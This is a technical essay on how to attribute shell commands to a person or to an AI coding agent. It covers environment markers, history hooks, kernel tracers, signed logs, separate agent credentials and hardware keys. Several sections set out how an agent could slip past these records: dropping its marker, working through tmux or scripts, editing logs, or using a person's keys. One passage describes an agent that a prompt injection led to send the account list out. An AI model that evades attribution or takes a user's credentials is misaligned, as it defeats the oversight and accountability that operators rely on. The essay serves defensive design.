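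Some checks in that list have little to do with who started a command. Laravel's library reports the agent Devin if the file `/opt/.devin` exists, and Copilot if the environment contains `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`. If Dana put that token in her shell's startup file, the library would report Copilot for everything she typed.

A more basic problem for an investigator is that a marker exists only in the memory of the running process and disappears when the process ends. On Linux, Dana could read it in the process's `environ` file under `/proc` while the command was running, but `rm` may finish in a fraction of a second. Audit events don't include environment variables, so some other program has to copy the marker into a log before the process ends.

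If a program does save the marker, it shows that the command inherited the variable from an earlier process. Usually the harness set it, but a command typed by a person can inherit it too. Suppose the agent starts a test server inside tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running in the background. Anthropic lists tmux sessions among the places where Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE`, and tmux passes the environment it started with to each new window. If Dana later opens a window in the same tmux and types a command there, that command also has `CLAUDECODE=1`.

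Markers also get lost. `sudo` removes most variables by default, a scheduled job starts with the scheduler's environment, and SSH doesn't normally pass the marker to web-1. Nothing on the machine checks whether the variable is accurate, so an agent can drop it with `env -u CLAUDECODE`, and Dana can add it by typing `CLAUDECODE=1` in front of her own command.

### When an editor sets the marker

According to Anthropic, editor extensions also set `CLAUDECODE` in the editor's built-in terminals, so a command that Dana types there can have the same marker as one from the agent. Version 2.1.172 of Claude Code added `CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION`, which the extensions don't set. This variable is better evidence of a tool call, but Claude Code also sets it for hooks and for the commands that draw its status line, and Dana's tmux window could inherit it too.

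Older builds of Cursor had a similar problem. `CURSOR_TRACE_ID` alone wasn't enough to distinguish the agent from a person in Cursor's terminal, so *is-ai-agent 0.4.0* also checks for an unusual value of `PAGER`, the variable that selects a program for displaying long text.

Suvadu, a tool that replaces shell history with a database, labels each command with an "executor". The detection table given by Appachi, in *How to Set Up AI Agent Tracking with Suvadu*, shows what some of those labels depend on:

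| Label in Suvadu | Editor whose terminals get it | Variable that Suvadu looks for |
|---|---|---|
| `vscode` | VS Code | `VSCODE_INJECTION` |
| `cursor` | Cursor | `CURSOR_INJECTION` |
| `windsurf` | Windsurf | `WINDSURF` |
| `pycharm` | PyCharm | `PYCHARM_HOSTED` |
| `intellij` | IntelliJ | `INTELLIJ_ENVIRONMENT_READER` |
| `antigravity` | Antigravity | `ANTIGRAVITY_AGENT` |

The editor sets the variable when it opens a terminal, and Suvadu applies the label to every command in that terminal. If Dana types `npm test` in VS Code, the label is `vscode`. That correctly shows where she typed the command, but people will read it as showing who ran it. Appachi himself reads it this way in a sample search for "All non-human commands (agents + IDE terminals)", which would return Dana's command.

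The problem is worse in Antigravity. According to its package documentation, Suvadu attributes a command to an agent when `ANTIGRAVITY_AGENT` is set. If the editor sets that variable in every terminal, as Appachi describes, Suvadu will also attribute commands a person types there to the agent.

According to Suvadu, the label "Human" depends on a check that the shell has an interactive terminal. An agent that writes into an ordinary terminal window can therefore pass the check. Suvadu's `suv wrap` command runs another command under any label the caller chooses. It is meant for agents and scripts that don't load Suvadu's shell set-up, but Dana could use it to record her own `rm` as Claude Code's.

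### Hooks

A hook makes the harness run a program of the user's choice at a fixed point in the agent's loop. With Claude Code and Atuin's hooks, a shell command goes through these steps:

1. The model's reply contains a call to the Bash tool.
2. The harness starts `atuin hook claude-code` and sends it a description of the call. Atuin saves the command, the working directory and the time, with `claude-code` as the author.
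3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness calls Atuin again, and Atuin adds the exit code and the duration.

Unlike a marker, the hook leaves a lasting entry for one tool call, and nothing inherits it. If Dana types in another window at the same moment, she doesn't trigger the hook. The entry is direct evidence of who submitted the command. For Thursday's deletion, the entry on her laptop would name the agent and contain the whole `ssh` command, including the directory on web-1.

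However, the hook receives only the command in the tool call. If the agent runs `bash cleanup.sh`, the entry contains that command but none of the commands in the script. Atuin also ignores tools other than the shell, so a deletion through an agent's file-editing tool leaves no entry.

The author field is weaker evidence when it contains a person's name. Atuin records people's commands through a separate set of hooks that work only in interactive shells. According to Atuin's *Shell Integration and Interoperability*, these hooks set the author to the value of `ATUIN_HISTORY_AUTHOR` or, if that is unset, to the local username. An entry by "dana" therefore shows that a line went through an interactive shell under her account and that nothing supplied another name. If an agent without hooks works in her terminal, its commands also get the author "dana". Atuin describes its default search as showing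 the user's own commands, but the filter accepts any entry "that's not agent-run".

Agent entries also have gaps, which differ by product. Atuin doesn't record commands that Hermes, Kiro or opencode run in the background. Copilot and Kiro don't give the hook an ID for each call, so two identical commands that run at the same time in one session become a single entry. An installed hook can also fail to run. Since version 0.160, Codex runs only hooks that the user has trusted, and Kiro's hooks need an engine that isn't the default in version 2.

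An entry doesn't always mean that the command ran, either. If Hermes or Kiro refuses a command, Atuin still saves it, with an exit code of -1. In opencode 2, Atuin saves a command when it finishes, and the duration includes any time spent waiting for permission. If Dana took a minute to click Allow, someone matching that entry to an event on web-1 by the second could miss the match.

A hook can even record the wrong agent. Grok Build, a coding agent, can run the hooks in Claude Code's settings file, so a program meant to receive Claude Code's commands can receive Grok's. Atuin handles this case by changing the author to `grok`, but a simple logging script that always writes "claude-code" would mislabel Grok's commands.

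Atuin can miss commands that Dana types inside opencode. It leaves them out of the agent's entries and recommends its shell integration for recording them, but the integration doesn't load if opencode runs her command in a non-interactive shell.

Some hooks also save the person's request. Appachi describes how Suvadu records each prompt a user submits to Claude Code and links it to the commands that follow. This can show whether Dana dictated a command or the model composed it. The link is based only on order, so it shows which request the agent was working on, but not whether that request caused the command. An instruction planted in a file could have caused it instead.

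### Elastic's deployment

The largest published deployment of these hooks is at Elastic, which used them to log what Cursor's agent did on its developers' machines. Cursor runs a 280-line bash script at 13 points, including when a session starts or ends, before and after a shell command, and when the agent reads a file. Each time, the script adds a line to a log on the developer's machine, and Elastic's endpoint software sends the line to a central database. A typical entry has the time, the user's name and email address, the computer, the agent, the model, the session ID and the command.

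After running the script on one laptop for about six weeks, the company installed it across its machines in May. In the first two months it collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users, or roughly 200 events per machine per day. The title of Elastic's account calls these events tool calls, but one shell command can produce three of them, one before it runs, one after it runs, and one for the successful use of a tool, so the number of commands must be much smaller. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, and nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line program instead of the editor.

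Elastic's script only records commands, though it could have blocked them, because Cursor can wait for a hook's response before it runs a command. The script returns "allow" before it writes anything to disk, and if it crashes without responding, Cursor goes ahead anyway, which engineers call failing open. Cursor has a setting that blocks the action instead, but Elastic expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down. As a result, a fault in the collector leaves a line missing from the log, which looks the same as if the agent had never run the command.

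Such faults have occurred with Cursor. It splits the path of a hook program at spaces, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran and produced no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so after Elastic's installation tool reported success on every machine, no events arrived until the developers restarted their editors.

The collector leaves out file contents, prompts and the model's replies, though command lines can still contain private material such as passwords. Elastic limits who can search the log, because it shows in detail how individual engineers work, and told staff before the rollout what it would collect. These limits seem sensible, and the company reports no objections to the basic idea. But without the prompts, the log can't show whether Dana dictated a command, asked for a result, or had nothing to do with it.

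Elastic acknowledges weaknesses in this approach. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script. On macOS, the user owns the log and can change it before the endpoint software sends it, and so could an agent running under the same account. Cursor also decides which events the hooks can record. On Linux machines, where Elastic distributes the hooks through its company Cursor account, an agent that a developer uses with a personal login is not logged.

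Elastic argues that a machine that stays active but stops producing events will stand out. That would help detect someone turning off the whole system, but not someone deleting a single line, and the question about web-1 concerns one command. If Elastic's log had no entry for that command, Dana may have typed it, but a crashed script, an editor nobody restarted, a personal login or an edited file could also explain the missing entry.

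### Following the agent's processes from the kernel

Tracing from the kernel avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the harness. On Linux, it usually uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. Loading a program also requires special privileges, so an agent running under Dana's ordinary account can't remove the tracer, though it might be able to if she can use `sudo` without a password.

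haolipeng's tracer for Claude Code shows the basic method. The user gives it the harness's process number. Each time any program starts on the machine, the tracer looks up the new process's parent, then that process's parent, and so on for up to ten steps. If it reaches the harness, it records the command. If it reaches process 1, the first process on the system, it gives up. This catches the commands inside `cleanup.sh` that a hook would miss, because the shell running the script descends from the harness too.

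The tracer cuts off a command's arguments at 256 bytes, so the end of a long command is missing. It also misses any process more than ten steps below the harness. Tracing a command back through its parent processes works only if every process along the way is still running, because Linux gives a process a new parent when its old one exits.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect processes with what the model wrote. It reads the traffic between the agent and its model inside the encryption library, where the text is not encrypted, and records the processes and files that the agent uses. To be linked to a reply, a command's process must descend from the agent. It should also start within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and its arguments should match text in the reply, such as a filename. A second language model then checks the combined record for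 problems.

A process's descent from the harness is evidence of who submitted the command, while text that matches a model's reply is evidence of who composed it. When Dana types `!npm test` into an agent's chat box, the process may descend from the harness, but no reply from the model contains the command. A tracer that used only descent would then wrongly attribute the command to the agent. The time window is less useful, because a command that waits for Dana's approval will normally start long after the window has closed.

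In one test, Zheng and colleagues had an agent build a program whose README file led it to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent then read the system's list of accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and combined them into 37, and the second model identified an attack. This case study shows that the method can work, but the paper doesn't report how often the method makes false links.

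They also measured how much the tracing slowed Claude Code on one server, with three runs per task. Exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling 0.4% longer, an average of 2.9%. The individual figures are rough because there were so few runs, but a slowdown this small is unlikely to deter anyone from using the tracing.

### Labels that spread through files

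Instead of walking up the chain, a tracer can attach a label to the agent's process and pass it on. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a tracer like this that also follows files. Four rules determine how the label spreads:

| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts another process or switches to another program | The new process gets the label, or the same process keeps it |
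| A labelled process writes to a file | The file gets the label |
| A process reads a labelled file | The process gets the label |
| A labelled process exits | Its parent gets the label |

The paper writes all four as one formula. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be a list with a 1 for every process or file that has the label at step $t$ and a 0 for the rest. Then

$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

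where $C^{(t)}$ is a table with a single 1, which marks the source and destination of the event at step $t$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplying and adding. If process $u$ writes to file $v$, the formula reduces to $\tau_v^{(t+1)} = \tau_v^{(t)} \lor \tau_u^{(t)}$, so the file has the label afterwards if either it or the process had it before. No event sets a 1 back to 0.

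Cui and colleagues tested the rules with a script that an agent started. The script wrote a file and renamed it, and a separate monitoring program, which the agent hadn't started, later read it. Langfuse, a tool that logs an agent's activity at the application level, traced the activity only as far as the file. Agent-Warden connected the monitoring program to the agent in all 120 runs (30 for each of its two versions on each of two machines). Because every run repeated the same planned scenario, the results show that the software is consistent, but not how often the label is misleading in a normal working day.

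Agent-Warden's label could be very misleading if someone read it as showing a command's origin. Suppose Dana's agent writes `notes.md`, and she types `cat notes.md` in her own shell. The `cat` process gets the label because it reads a labelled file, and when it exits, it passes the label to its parent, Dana's shell. Under these rules, every later command she types in that shell starts out labelled. Cui and colleagues intend the label to mean that the agent had some causal connection with a process, and they accept that it will be applied to too many processes. Agent-Warden also records each step by which the label spread, so an investigator who wants to know who submitted a command can follow only the steps in which one process started another.

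The extra reach helps with the cleanup script that a model wrote and Dana scheduled for next month only if the label on the script's file lasts until then, so that the shell reading the file can pick it up. A month is probably too long, because the labels exist only in memory. They are lost if the machine restarts or if the kernel drops its record of the file to free space.

The overhead was small here too. In an artificial workload that started processes and handled files in 1,000 cycles, the two versions added 0.2% and 1.1% to the running time on a desktop-class processor and 3.5% on a slower ARM machine. On the faster machine, the differences between runs were larger than the average overhead.

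### Where the chain of processes breaks

A tracer that runs only on web-1 can't trace Thursday's deletion to the harness, because the harness isn't in the chain of processes there. A tracer on the laptop can follow the harness to a shell and then to `ssh`, whose arguments contain the whole deletion command. If the agent had instead opened a session and entered the command at the server's prompt, the laptop's process trace would contain only `ssh web-1`.

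A scheduler breaks the chain on a single machine. If the agent adds a job to Dana's schedule, the process that later runs the job is a child of the scheduler, which started when the machine did. The harness may have exited weeks earlier.

Long-running services cause the same break without any delay. To start a container, an isolated environment for a program, an agent sends a request to a service such as Docker, and the service starts the processes. The break can also happen with tmux. If Dana already has a tmux session open, the agent can tell tmux to type `rm` and press Enter in her window. The command then descends from Dana's shell and has no marker. A hook would have recorded the instruction to tmux, which is a good reason to keep a hook log as well as a process trace.

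In July 2026, Elastic's software flagged ngrok, a program that makes a local service reachable from the internet, running under an ordinary shell on a developer's Mac. Later the same day, ngrok also appeared under launchd, the Mac's first process, which starts background services. A Claude Code session on that machine had installed services to keep ngrok connections open, which would explain the change. An analyst who saw only the later event would have found no agent among ngrok's ancestor processes.

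Agent-Warden has a related problem when a process outlives the one that started it. The kernel assigns a new parent, often the service manager systemd, and when the process exits, the last of the four rules can pass the label to the new parent instead of the original one. All these tracers also need a list of processes to follow. If Dana installs a new agent and nobody adds it to the list, the tracers record nothing for its commands, just as they record nothing for hers.

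### Signed entries

A signature protects a record after it is written. Agensic, another history tool, uses Ed25519, a common signature method that Dana's SSH key also uses. Signing an entry with a private key produces a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check fails if even one character of the entry changes.

*Why terminal autocomplete is still terrible (and what I built instead)* lists three of the labels that Leodori's tool, Agensic, gives to commands: `HUMAN_TYPED`, `AI_SUGGESTED_HUMAN_RAN` and `AI_EXECUTED`. The second label improves on a two-way split because it separates who wrote a command from who ran it. It presumably works for suggestions that Agensic made itself. If Dana copied a line from a chatbot in her browser, the tool would have no obvious way to detect that.

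The signature applies only to commands that an agent executed. Agensic's *Know what your AI agents actually did* calls the result "Tamper-proof logs that hold up in forensic audits," which overstates what a signature can show. A valid signature shows that something used the private key to sign the entry and that the entry hasn't changed since, but not whether the label was true when the tool signed it.

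Agensic signs entries locally, on the machine where the agent runs, so others may be able to use the key. If the key is in a file that Dana's account can read, her agent can read it too. The agent could then sign an entry for a command that nobody ran, and Dana could sign one that blames the agent for a deletion she made herself. Secure hardware can stop programs from copying the key, but if it signs whatever Dana's programs send it, the agent can still get false entries signed.

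If entries are signed separately, someone could also delete the entry for Thursday's command and the others would still be valid. To detect that, each entry has to include a sequence number or a fingerprint of the previous entry, and even then someone has to notice if the last few entries disappear. Because Agensic doesn't sign human commands, writing an entry labeled `HUMAN_TYPED` doesn't require a key.

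The personal blog post *co authored by is a lie* describes a more careful arrangement for signing changes to source code. Each agent has its own key, the person has another, and a script selects the key of whichever agent is active. Signing an entry with the wrong agent's key would then take a mistake in the script or a deliberate act, rather than happening by default. But the signature still depends on the script selecting the right key. If Dana saves a change while the script has Claude marked as active, Dana's work gets a valid signature in Claude's name.

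### Why "human" is usually what remains

All of these methods depend on an agent doing something recognisable, such as setting a variable, making a tool call or starting a process, and typing leaves no equivalent sign. Suvadu's "Human" requires an interactive terminal, Atuin's user entries are the ones without an agent's name, and Agensic's `HUMAN_TYPED` has no signature. Although these records can support the claim that an agent ran a command, the claim that a person typed one usually rests on not finding an agent.

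How strongly a missing entry suggests that a person ran the command depends on the hook's coverage. Suppose a hook records 95% of an agent's commands and never records a person's. A missing entry then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for agent versus person, which is strong evidence that the agent didn't run the command. But suppose the missing 5% are all the commands the agent ran in the background. The hook then records no background commands, whoever runs them, so the ratio for those commands is 1 and a missing entry is not evidence either way. An investigator needs the coverage for the kind of command and the machine being investigated, because the overall figure can be badly misleading.

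The table applies this to the two deletions, on the assumption that the company had set up all four kinds of record on both machines, that the agent on the laptop was Claude Code, and that Dana used a plain terminal window outside her editor.

| Record | Agent on Thursday: laptop | Agent on Thursday: web-1 | Dana on Tuesday: laptop | Dana on Tuesday: web-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | `CLAUDECODE=1` on `ssh`, if a program saved it | None | None | None |
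| History with hooks (Atuin) | Whole `ssh` command, author `claude-code` | No entry | `ssh web-1`, author `dana` | `rm` line, author `dana` |
| Trace of agent processes | `ssh` descends from the harness | No event | No event | No event |
| Signed history (Agensic) | Signed entry, `AI_EXECUTED` | Probably no entry | Unsigned entry, `HUMAN_TYPED` | Unsigned entry, `HUMAN_TYPED` |

All the strong evidence is in the first column. A company that installed everything on its servers but left out its developers' laptops would have none of this evidence.

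On web-1, the two history tools seem to distinguish Tuesday's activity from Thursday's, but only because Dana used an interactive shell and the agent didn't. If the agent had logged in and entered `rm` at the server's prompt, Atuin on web-1 would have saved the line with the author "dana", and Suvadu's terminal check would have classified it as human. Responders who trusted those entries would have blamed Dana, unless they also collected the agent's records from her laptop.

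## Credentials that separate agents from people

The logs on web-1 record which credential was used, and on both days it was Dana's. If her company gives the agent its own credential, the same logs can show whether Dana or the agent submitted a command.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues for credentials that separate agents from people. It calls the common practice of logging an agent's calls as the user's own a "black hole for accountability and forensics". Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, add that the connection itself should prove the agent's identity. If a server instead accepts a name the agent writes in its request, the agent can choose who it appears to be. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that builds such a system and report no measurements, so their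 paper explains the design but doesn't show how well it works.

Besides helping investigators, separate credentials would let the company cancel the agent's key on Thursday afternoon while Dana keeps working, or give the agent less access than she has. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent always have its own identity. When it does a task for one person, each request should carry that person's identity too. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do, and the logs show both names.

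### A separate account

The simplest change is to create an account on web-1 called `dana-agent`, with user ID 1001, and have the agent log in to it. Thursday's audit event then has `auid=1001` and `uid=1001`, while Tuesday's has 1000 in both fields. The SSH log also shows a different account name.

The new account can delete the release only if an administrator lets it write to the relevant directories. Without that permission, `rm` would start and then fail, and the audit log would still show the agent's attempt. With ordinary file permissions, the agent also can't edit Dana's shell history on web-1 or read private keys she keeps there.

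How the agent gets into the account affects what the log shows. If Dana logs in to web-1 as herself and starts the harness with `sudo -u dana-agent`, her login ID stays the same and only the user ID changes:

| How the command starts on web-1 | `auid` | `uid` |
|---|---|---|
| Dana types `rm` | 1000 | 1000 |
| The agent logs in as `dana-agent` and runs `rm` | 1001 | 1001 |
| Dana starts the harness with `sudo -u dana-agent`, and it runs `rm` | 1000 | 1001 |
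| The same harness runs `sudo rm` | 1000 | 0 |
| Dana types `sudo rm` | 1000 | 0 |

The event with 1000 and 1001 is the most informative, because it shows that a process under the agent's account descends from Dana's login. But if the agent uses `sudo` to become root, the event no longer contains the agent's account number and has the same IDs as one for a command that Dana typed. The `sudo` log would still name `dana-agent`. The company can avoid the problem by not letting the agent's account use `sudo`.

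### A separate key or certificate

A company with hundreds of servers may not want a second account for every engineer. It can keep the account "dana" and give the agent its own SSH key. The server then logs a different fingerprint on each day, as in these constructed lines:

```
Tuesday:  Accepted publickey for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 50822 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:DANAEXAMPLE
Thursday: Accepted publickey for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 51514 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:AGENTEXAMPLE
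```

The audit event for `rm` still has 1000 in both identity fields, so investigators have to connect it to the right login. They can usually do this through the SSH server's process number, which appears in the server's log and in the audit record that assigns the session number. This doesn't identify the agent if its `ssh` command reuses a connection that Dana opened earlier, because the agent's key is then not used. The harness therefore needs SSH settings that turn off connection sharing.

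A fingerprint is also meaningless unless someone has kept a list of whose key it is. An SSH certificate solves this by including a description. The company runs a certificate authority, a service that signs an agent's public key together with an expiry time and a text called the key ID. OpenSSH's server writes that text in its log:

```
Accepted publickey for dana from 203.0.113.24 port 51514 ssh2: ED25519-CERT SHA256:AGENTEXAMPLE
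  ID release-agent-for-dana (serial 4021) CA ED25519 SHA256:CAEXAMPLE
```

Neither Dana nor the agent can change the key ID without making the certificate invalid. The SSH log normally omits the command the client requests, but the certificate can also force the server to run a program chosen by the company instead of that command. OpenSSH passes the requested command to the program in a variable, so the program can log the command next to the agent's name before running it.

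However, the agent still runs as "dana" on the server, so it could add another key to her list of accepted keys and log in with that key next time. To prevent this, an administrator should keep the list in a file that only root can change.

### A credential that names both parties

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The program instead presents a token, often a short piece of signed data, with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a token that can name both a person and the party acting for her. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published it as RFC 8693 in 2020.

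SSH servers don't normally accept these tokens, so suppose that the company runs a small web service on web-1 that deletes releases on request. On Thursday the deletion would go through these steps:

1. The harness sends the company's authorization server two tokens, one that identifies Dana and one that identifies the agent.
2. The authorization server checks both. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` field that lists who is allowed to act for her.
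3. The authorization server issues a new token that names both parties and expires within minutes.
4. The agent sends the new token with its request. The web service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, then deletes the release and writes a log line.

The contents of the new token could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://releases.example.com",
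  "exp": 1790869500,
  "scope": "releases:delete",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "release-agent@example.com"
  }
}
```

The fields `iss` and `aud` identify the server that issued the token and the service it is for. The outer `sub`, short for subject, is the person whose rights the token carries, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the party using them. From Dana's own token on Tuesday and this one on Thursday, the service could write:

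```
2026-09-29T14:02:11Z delete release=2026-09-14 subject=dana@example.com actor=none
2026-10-01T15:40:05Z delete release=2026-09-14 subject=dana@example.com actor=release-agent@example.com
```

Thursday's line shows whose authority the deletion used and who submitted it. It doesn't show who composed the request or whether anyone approved it.

The actor in an `act` field can be a person or an AI. In the RFC's example, the subject is `user@example.com` and the actor is `admin@example.com`, who could be a person on a help desk. Someone reading the log has to know already that `release-agent` is software.

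Tuesday's line, which has no actor, is weaker evidence than it looks because the RFC also allows a program to get a token that names only the user. The RFC calls this impersonation, and it makes the program "indistinguishable" from the user to any service that receives the token. So `actor=none` points to Dana only if the authorization server never issues such tokens to agents and the agent can't obtain hers.

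If Dana's agent hands the deletion to a second agent, the new token can contain one `act` field inside another. The outer field identifies the current actor, and the inner field identifies the earlier one. Services must ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, but can log them. Those logs could help trace a task back to its start, which Nian and colleagues found was impossible in their example of agent A and agent B.

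### What cloud logs can hold

Cloud providers can log two names in a similar way. On AWS, the agent could take on a role, a set of permissions with temporary keys, instead of using Dana's own access key. When it asks for the role, it can supply a "source identity", which stays fixed for as long as the temporary keys work. The CloudTrail event for the deleted snapshot would then include something like this:

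```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/release-agent/task-81",
  "sessionContext": { "sourceIdentity": "dana" }
}
```

The program that requests the role chooses the source identity, so the company has to write a rule that rejects any value except the requesting user's name. Google Cloud has a comparable arrangement, in which one identity borrows a service account, an account meant for software. Its audit logs can name the service account as the caller and have a field for the identity that borrowed it.

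These features predate coding agents and don't require a definition of an agent. They work only if someone creates the separate role or service account and the agent uses it.

### Standards still in progress

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working on guidance, so companies can't yet follow a finished NIST design. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk, reports more than 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as planned. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI", offers a summary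 of the comments and invites more.

The idea that every agent should have its own identity has broad support. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends it. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds the same view in filings to NIST from Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others, which want agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that a company can cancel quickly. Some of these companies sell identity products, so their support is not very surprising.

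Two IETF drafts by individual contributors, neither an adopted standard, address gaps in the `act` field. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for representing one party acting for another, because different kinds of token lack a consistent way to do so. The structure includes a field for the kind of party the actor is, which could remove the need to guess whether `release-agent` is a person. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) deals with longer chains. RFC 8693 allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the list as one token is exchanged for another, so an earlier agent could drop out of the record.

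Another IETF proposal, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent's operator sign the agent's web requests so that a website can check where they came from. It is intended for agents that control a browser. If such an agent clicks through a website where Dana is already logged in, it uses her session and needs no token of its own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes these clicks as nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's own. A signed request would at least show the site that an agent's software sent it.

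### Objections to separate identities

Dana can use the agent's credential too, so a command logged under it may be hers. If she can start a program as `dana-agent`, she can also start a shell as `dana-agent` and type `rm`. If the agent's key is in a file she can read, she can use it to log in to web-1. She might do this by accident, or to make the agent look responsible for her mistake.

A company can make this harder by issuing credentials only to software it recognises. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform checks what a program is and where it is running, then gives it a credential that expires within minutes, so nobody has to copy a key into a file. This works best on servers the company controls. Dana can probably get around it on a laptop where she is the administrator, so the agent's name in a log is better evidence against an accidental mix-up than against a deliberate one.

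The reverse problem, an agent using a person's credentials, is more serious. An agent that runs under Dana's account on her laptop can use her SSH key even if it has its own. It can read the key file or ask `ssh-agent`, a key-holding program unrelated to AI, to sign a login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about weak identity practices, warns that an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may find forgotten credentials and use them to get more access. If a server rejects the agent's own key, the agent has an obvious reason to try Dana's.

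Suppose the agent submits 20 deletions on web-1 and Dana submits 80, always with her own key. If the agent uses her key for 1 of its 20 deletions, the log records 81 deletions under her key, and about 1% of them are the agent's. If it uses her key for 10, its share rises to 10 out of 90, or 11%. The log has the same format in both cases, so investigators can't tell from it that the separation has failed.

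Moving the keys to a password vault may not protect them. Thakker notes that a vault on the agent's own machine has "only moved" the secret. A better defence is to run the agent under a separate account on the laptop as well, or in a container without access to Dana's files or her `ssh-agent`. For web tokens, a method called DPoP ties each token to a private key, so a program can't use a stolen token unless it can also use the key.

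Developers may want the agent to have their access. An agent that can do whatever Dana can do is more useful, and she doesn't have to ask an administrator each time it needs another directory. NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer to work locally and that sharing an account is convenient. Using two accounts can also make it harder to share files, because each account creates files that the other may not be able to change.

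For attribution, an agent needs its own account name but not different permissions. The company could give `dana-agent` every permission that `dana` has on web-1, and anyone reading the logs could still tell them apart. Security staff would probably object, since a poisoned README file could then do as much damage as before, but the company can settle that later. If it insists on tight permissions from the first day, some developers will go back to letting agents use their accounts, and the logs will be no better than they are now.

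Many older servers accept only a single username or key and have nowhere to put a second name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests placing a gateway in front of them that accepts a token naming both Dana and the agent, then contacts the old server with whatever credential that server understands. The old server's log names only the gateway, so the gateway has to log both names and enough detail to match each request to the server's entry. Without that log, the gateway makes attribution worse. Thakker gives the example of a proxy with one shared credential, which makes every agent look identical.

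### Evidence that a person was there

When agents have their own credentials, a log entry under "dana" suggests that she ran the command, but mainly because the entry isn't under an agent's name. A hardware security key can add positive evidence that a person was involved. This small device, often plugged into a USB port, holds a private key and normally signs with it only after someone touches the device. Most of these devices follow the FIDO2 industry standard.

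OpenSSH has supported them since version 8.2, released in 2020. Dana can create a key of the type `ed25519-sk`, and each new connection then goes like this:

1. The server and the SSH client on her laptop set up an encrypted connection, which has a unique session identifier.
2. The client prepares the data to sign. This includes the session identifier, the account name and the public key.
3. The client sends a hash, or short fingerprint, of that data to the device, which waits for a touch.
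4. The device signs the hash together with a counter and a set of flags. One flag records that someone touched the device, and another that the person also entered a PIN or used a fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature and, by default, refuses the login if the touch flag is missing.

The agent can start this process, but it can't touch the device. If it tries to use Dana's key while she is at lunch, the login fails. The company could give Dana a key that needs a touch and the agent a separate one that doesn't. The agent could then work unattended under its own name, and it would have trouble logging in under hers.

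The touch flag shows that somebody touched the device, but not that it was Dana, although requiring a PIN or fingerprint helps with that. A program can also imitate a security key and set the flag without any touch, so the company should check the manufacturer's certificate when it registers a key. The normal SSH log shows the type of key but not the flags, so investigators need the server's settings from that day to know whether it would have refused a login without a touch.

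### Not-a-Bot

Long before coding agents existed, researchers tried to certify that input came from a person. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) describes NAB, a system designed to help services distinguish people's requests from those sent by hijacked computers. NAB placed a small trusted program called an attester beneath the operating system on the user's computer, where malware couldn't easily alter it. The attester monitored the keyboard and mouse. To send an email or web request, an application requested a certificate, which the attester issued only if it had detected recent physical input.

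The researchers recorded the keyboard and mouse activity of 328 people at Intel and combined it with examples of spam and other attacks. They estimated that NAB would cut the spam that got past a well-tuned filter by more than 92% without marking any legitimate email as spam.

NAB did not check that the person had meant to send the message. Malware could wait until the user typed something and then request a certificate for its own email. The system was still useful against spam because requiring recent input limited malware to roughly the pace of a person's activity, and a spammer needs to send many messages. That limit would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong release, which takes only one command. Dana is also likely to be typing while her agent works, perhaps in another window or to the agent itself, so a certificate of recent input would be very weak evidence of who submitted that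 command.

### What a touch covers

A security key is more selective than NAB because Dana has to touch the device for a particular request. But the data signed at an SSH login doesn't include a command, because the client sends the command only after the server accepts the login. If Dana touches her key at 09:00 and leaves the session open, her agent can write `rm` into that terminal at 15:40, and the only recorded touch is from 09:00. The `mfaAuthenticated` field in CloudTrail has the same limit.

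The company could ask for more touches, in ways that cover different things:

| When the device asks for a touch | What it signs | What the touch shows |
|---|---|---|
| At each SSH login | The session identifier and account name, but no command | Someone was present when the connection opened |
| At each `sudo` command, using an add-on | A random number | Someone was present just before the command |
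| At each request to a special deletion service | A hash that includes the command | Someone was present and allowed a request containing that command |

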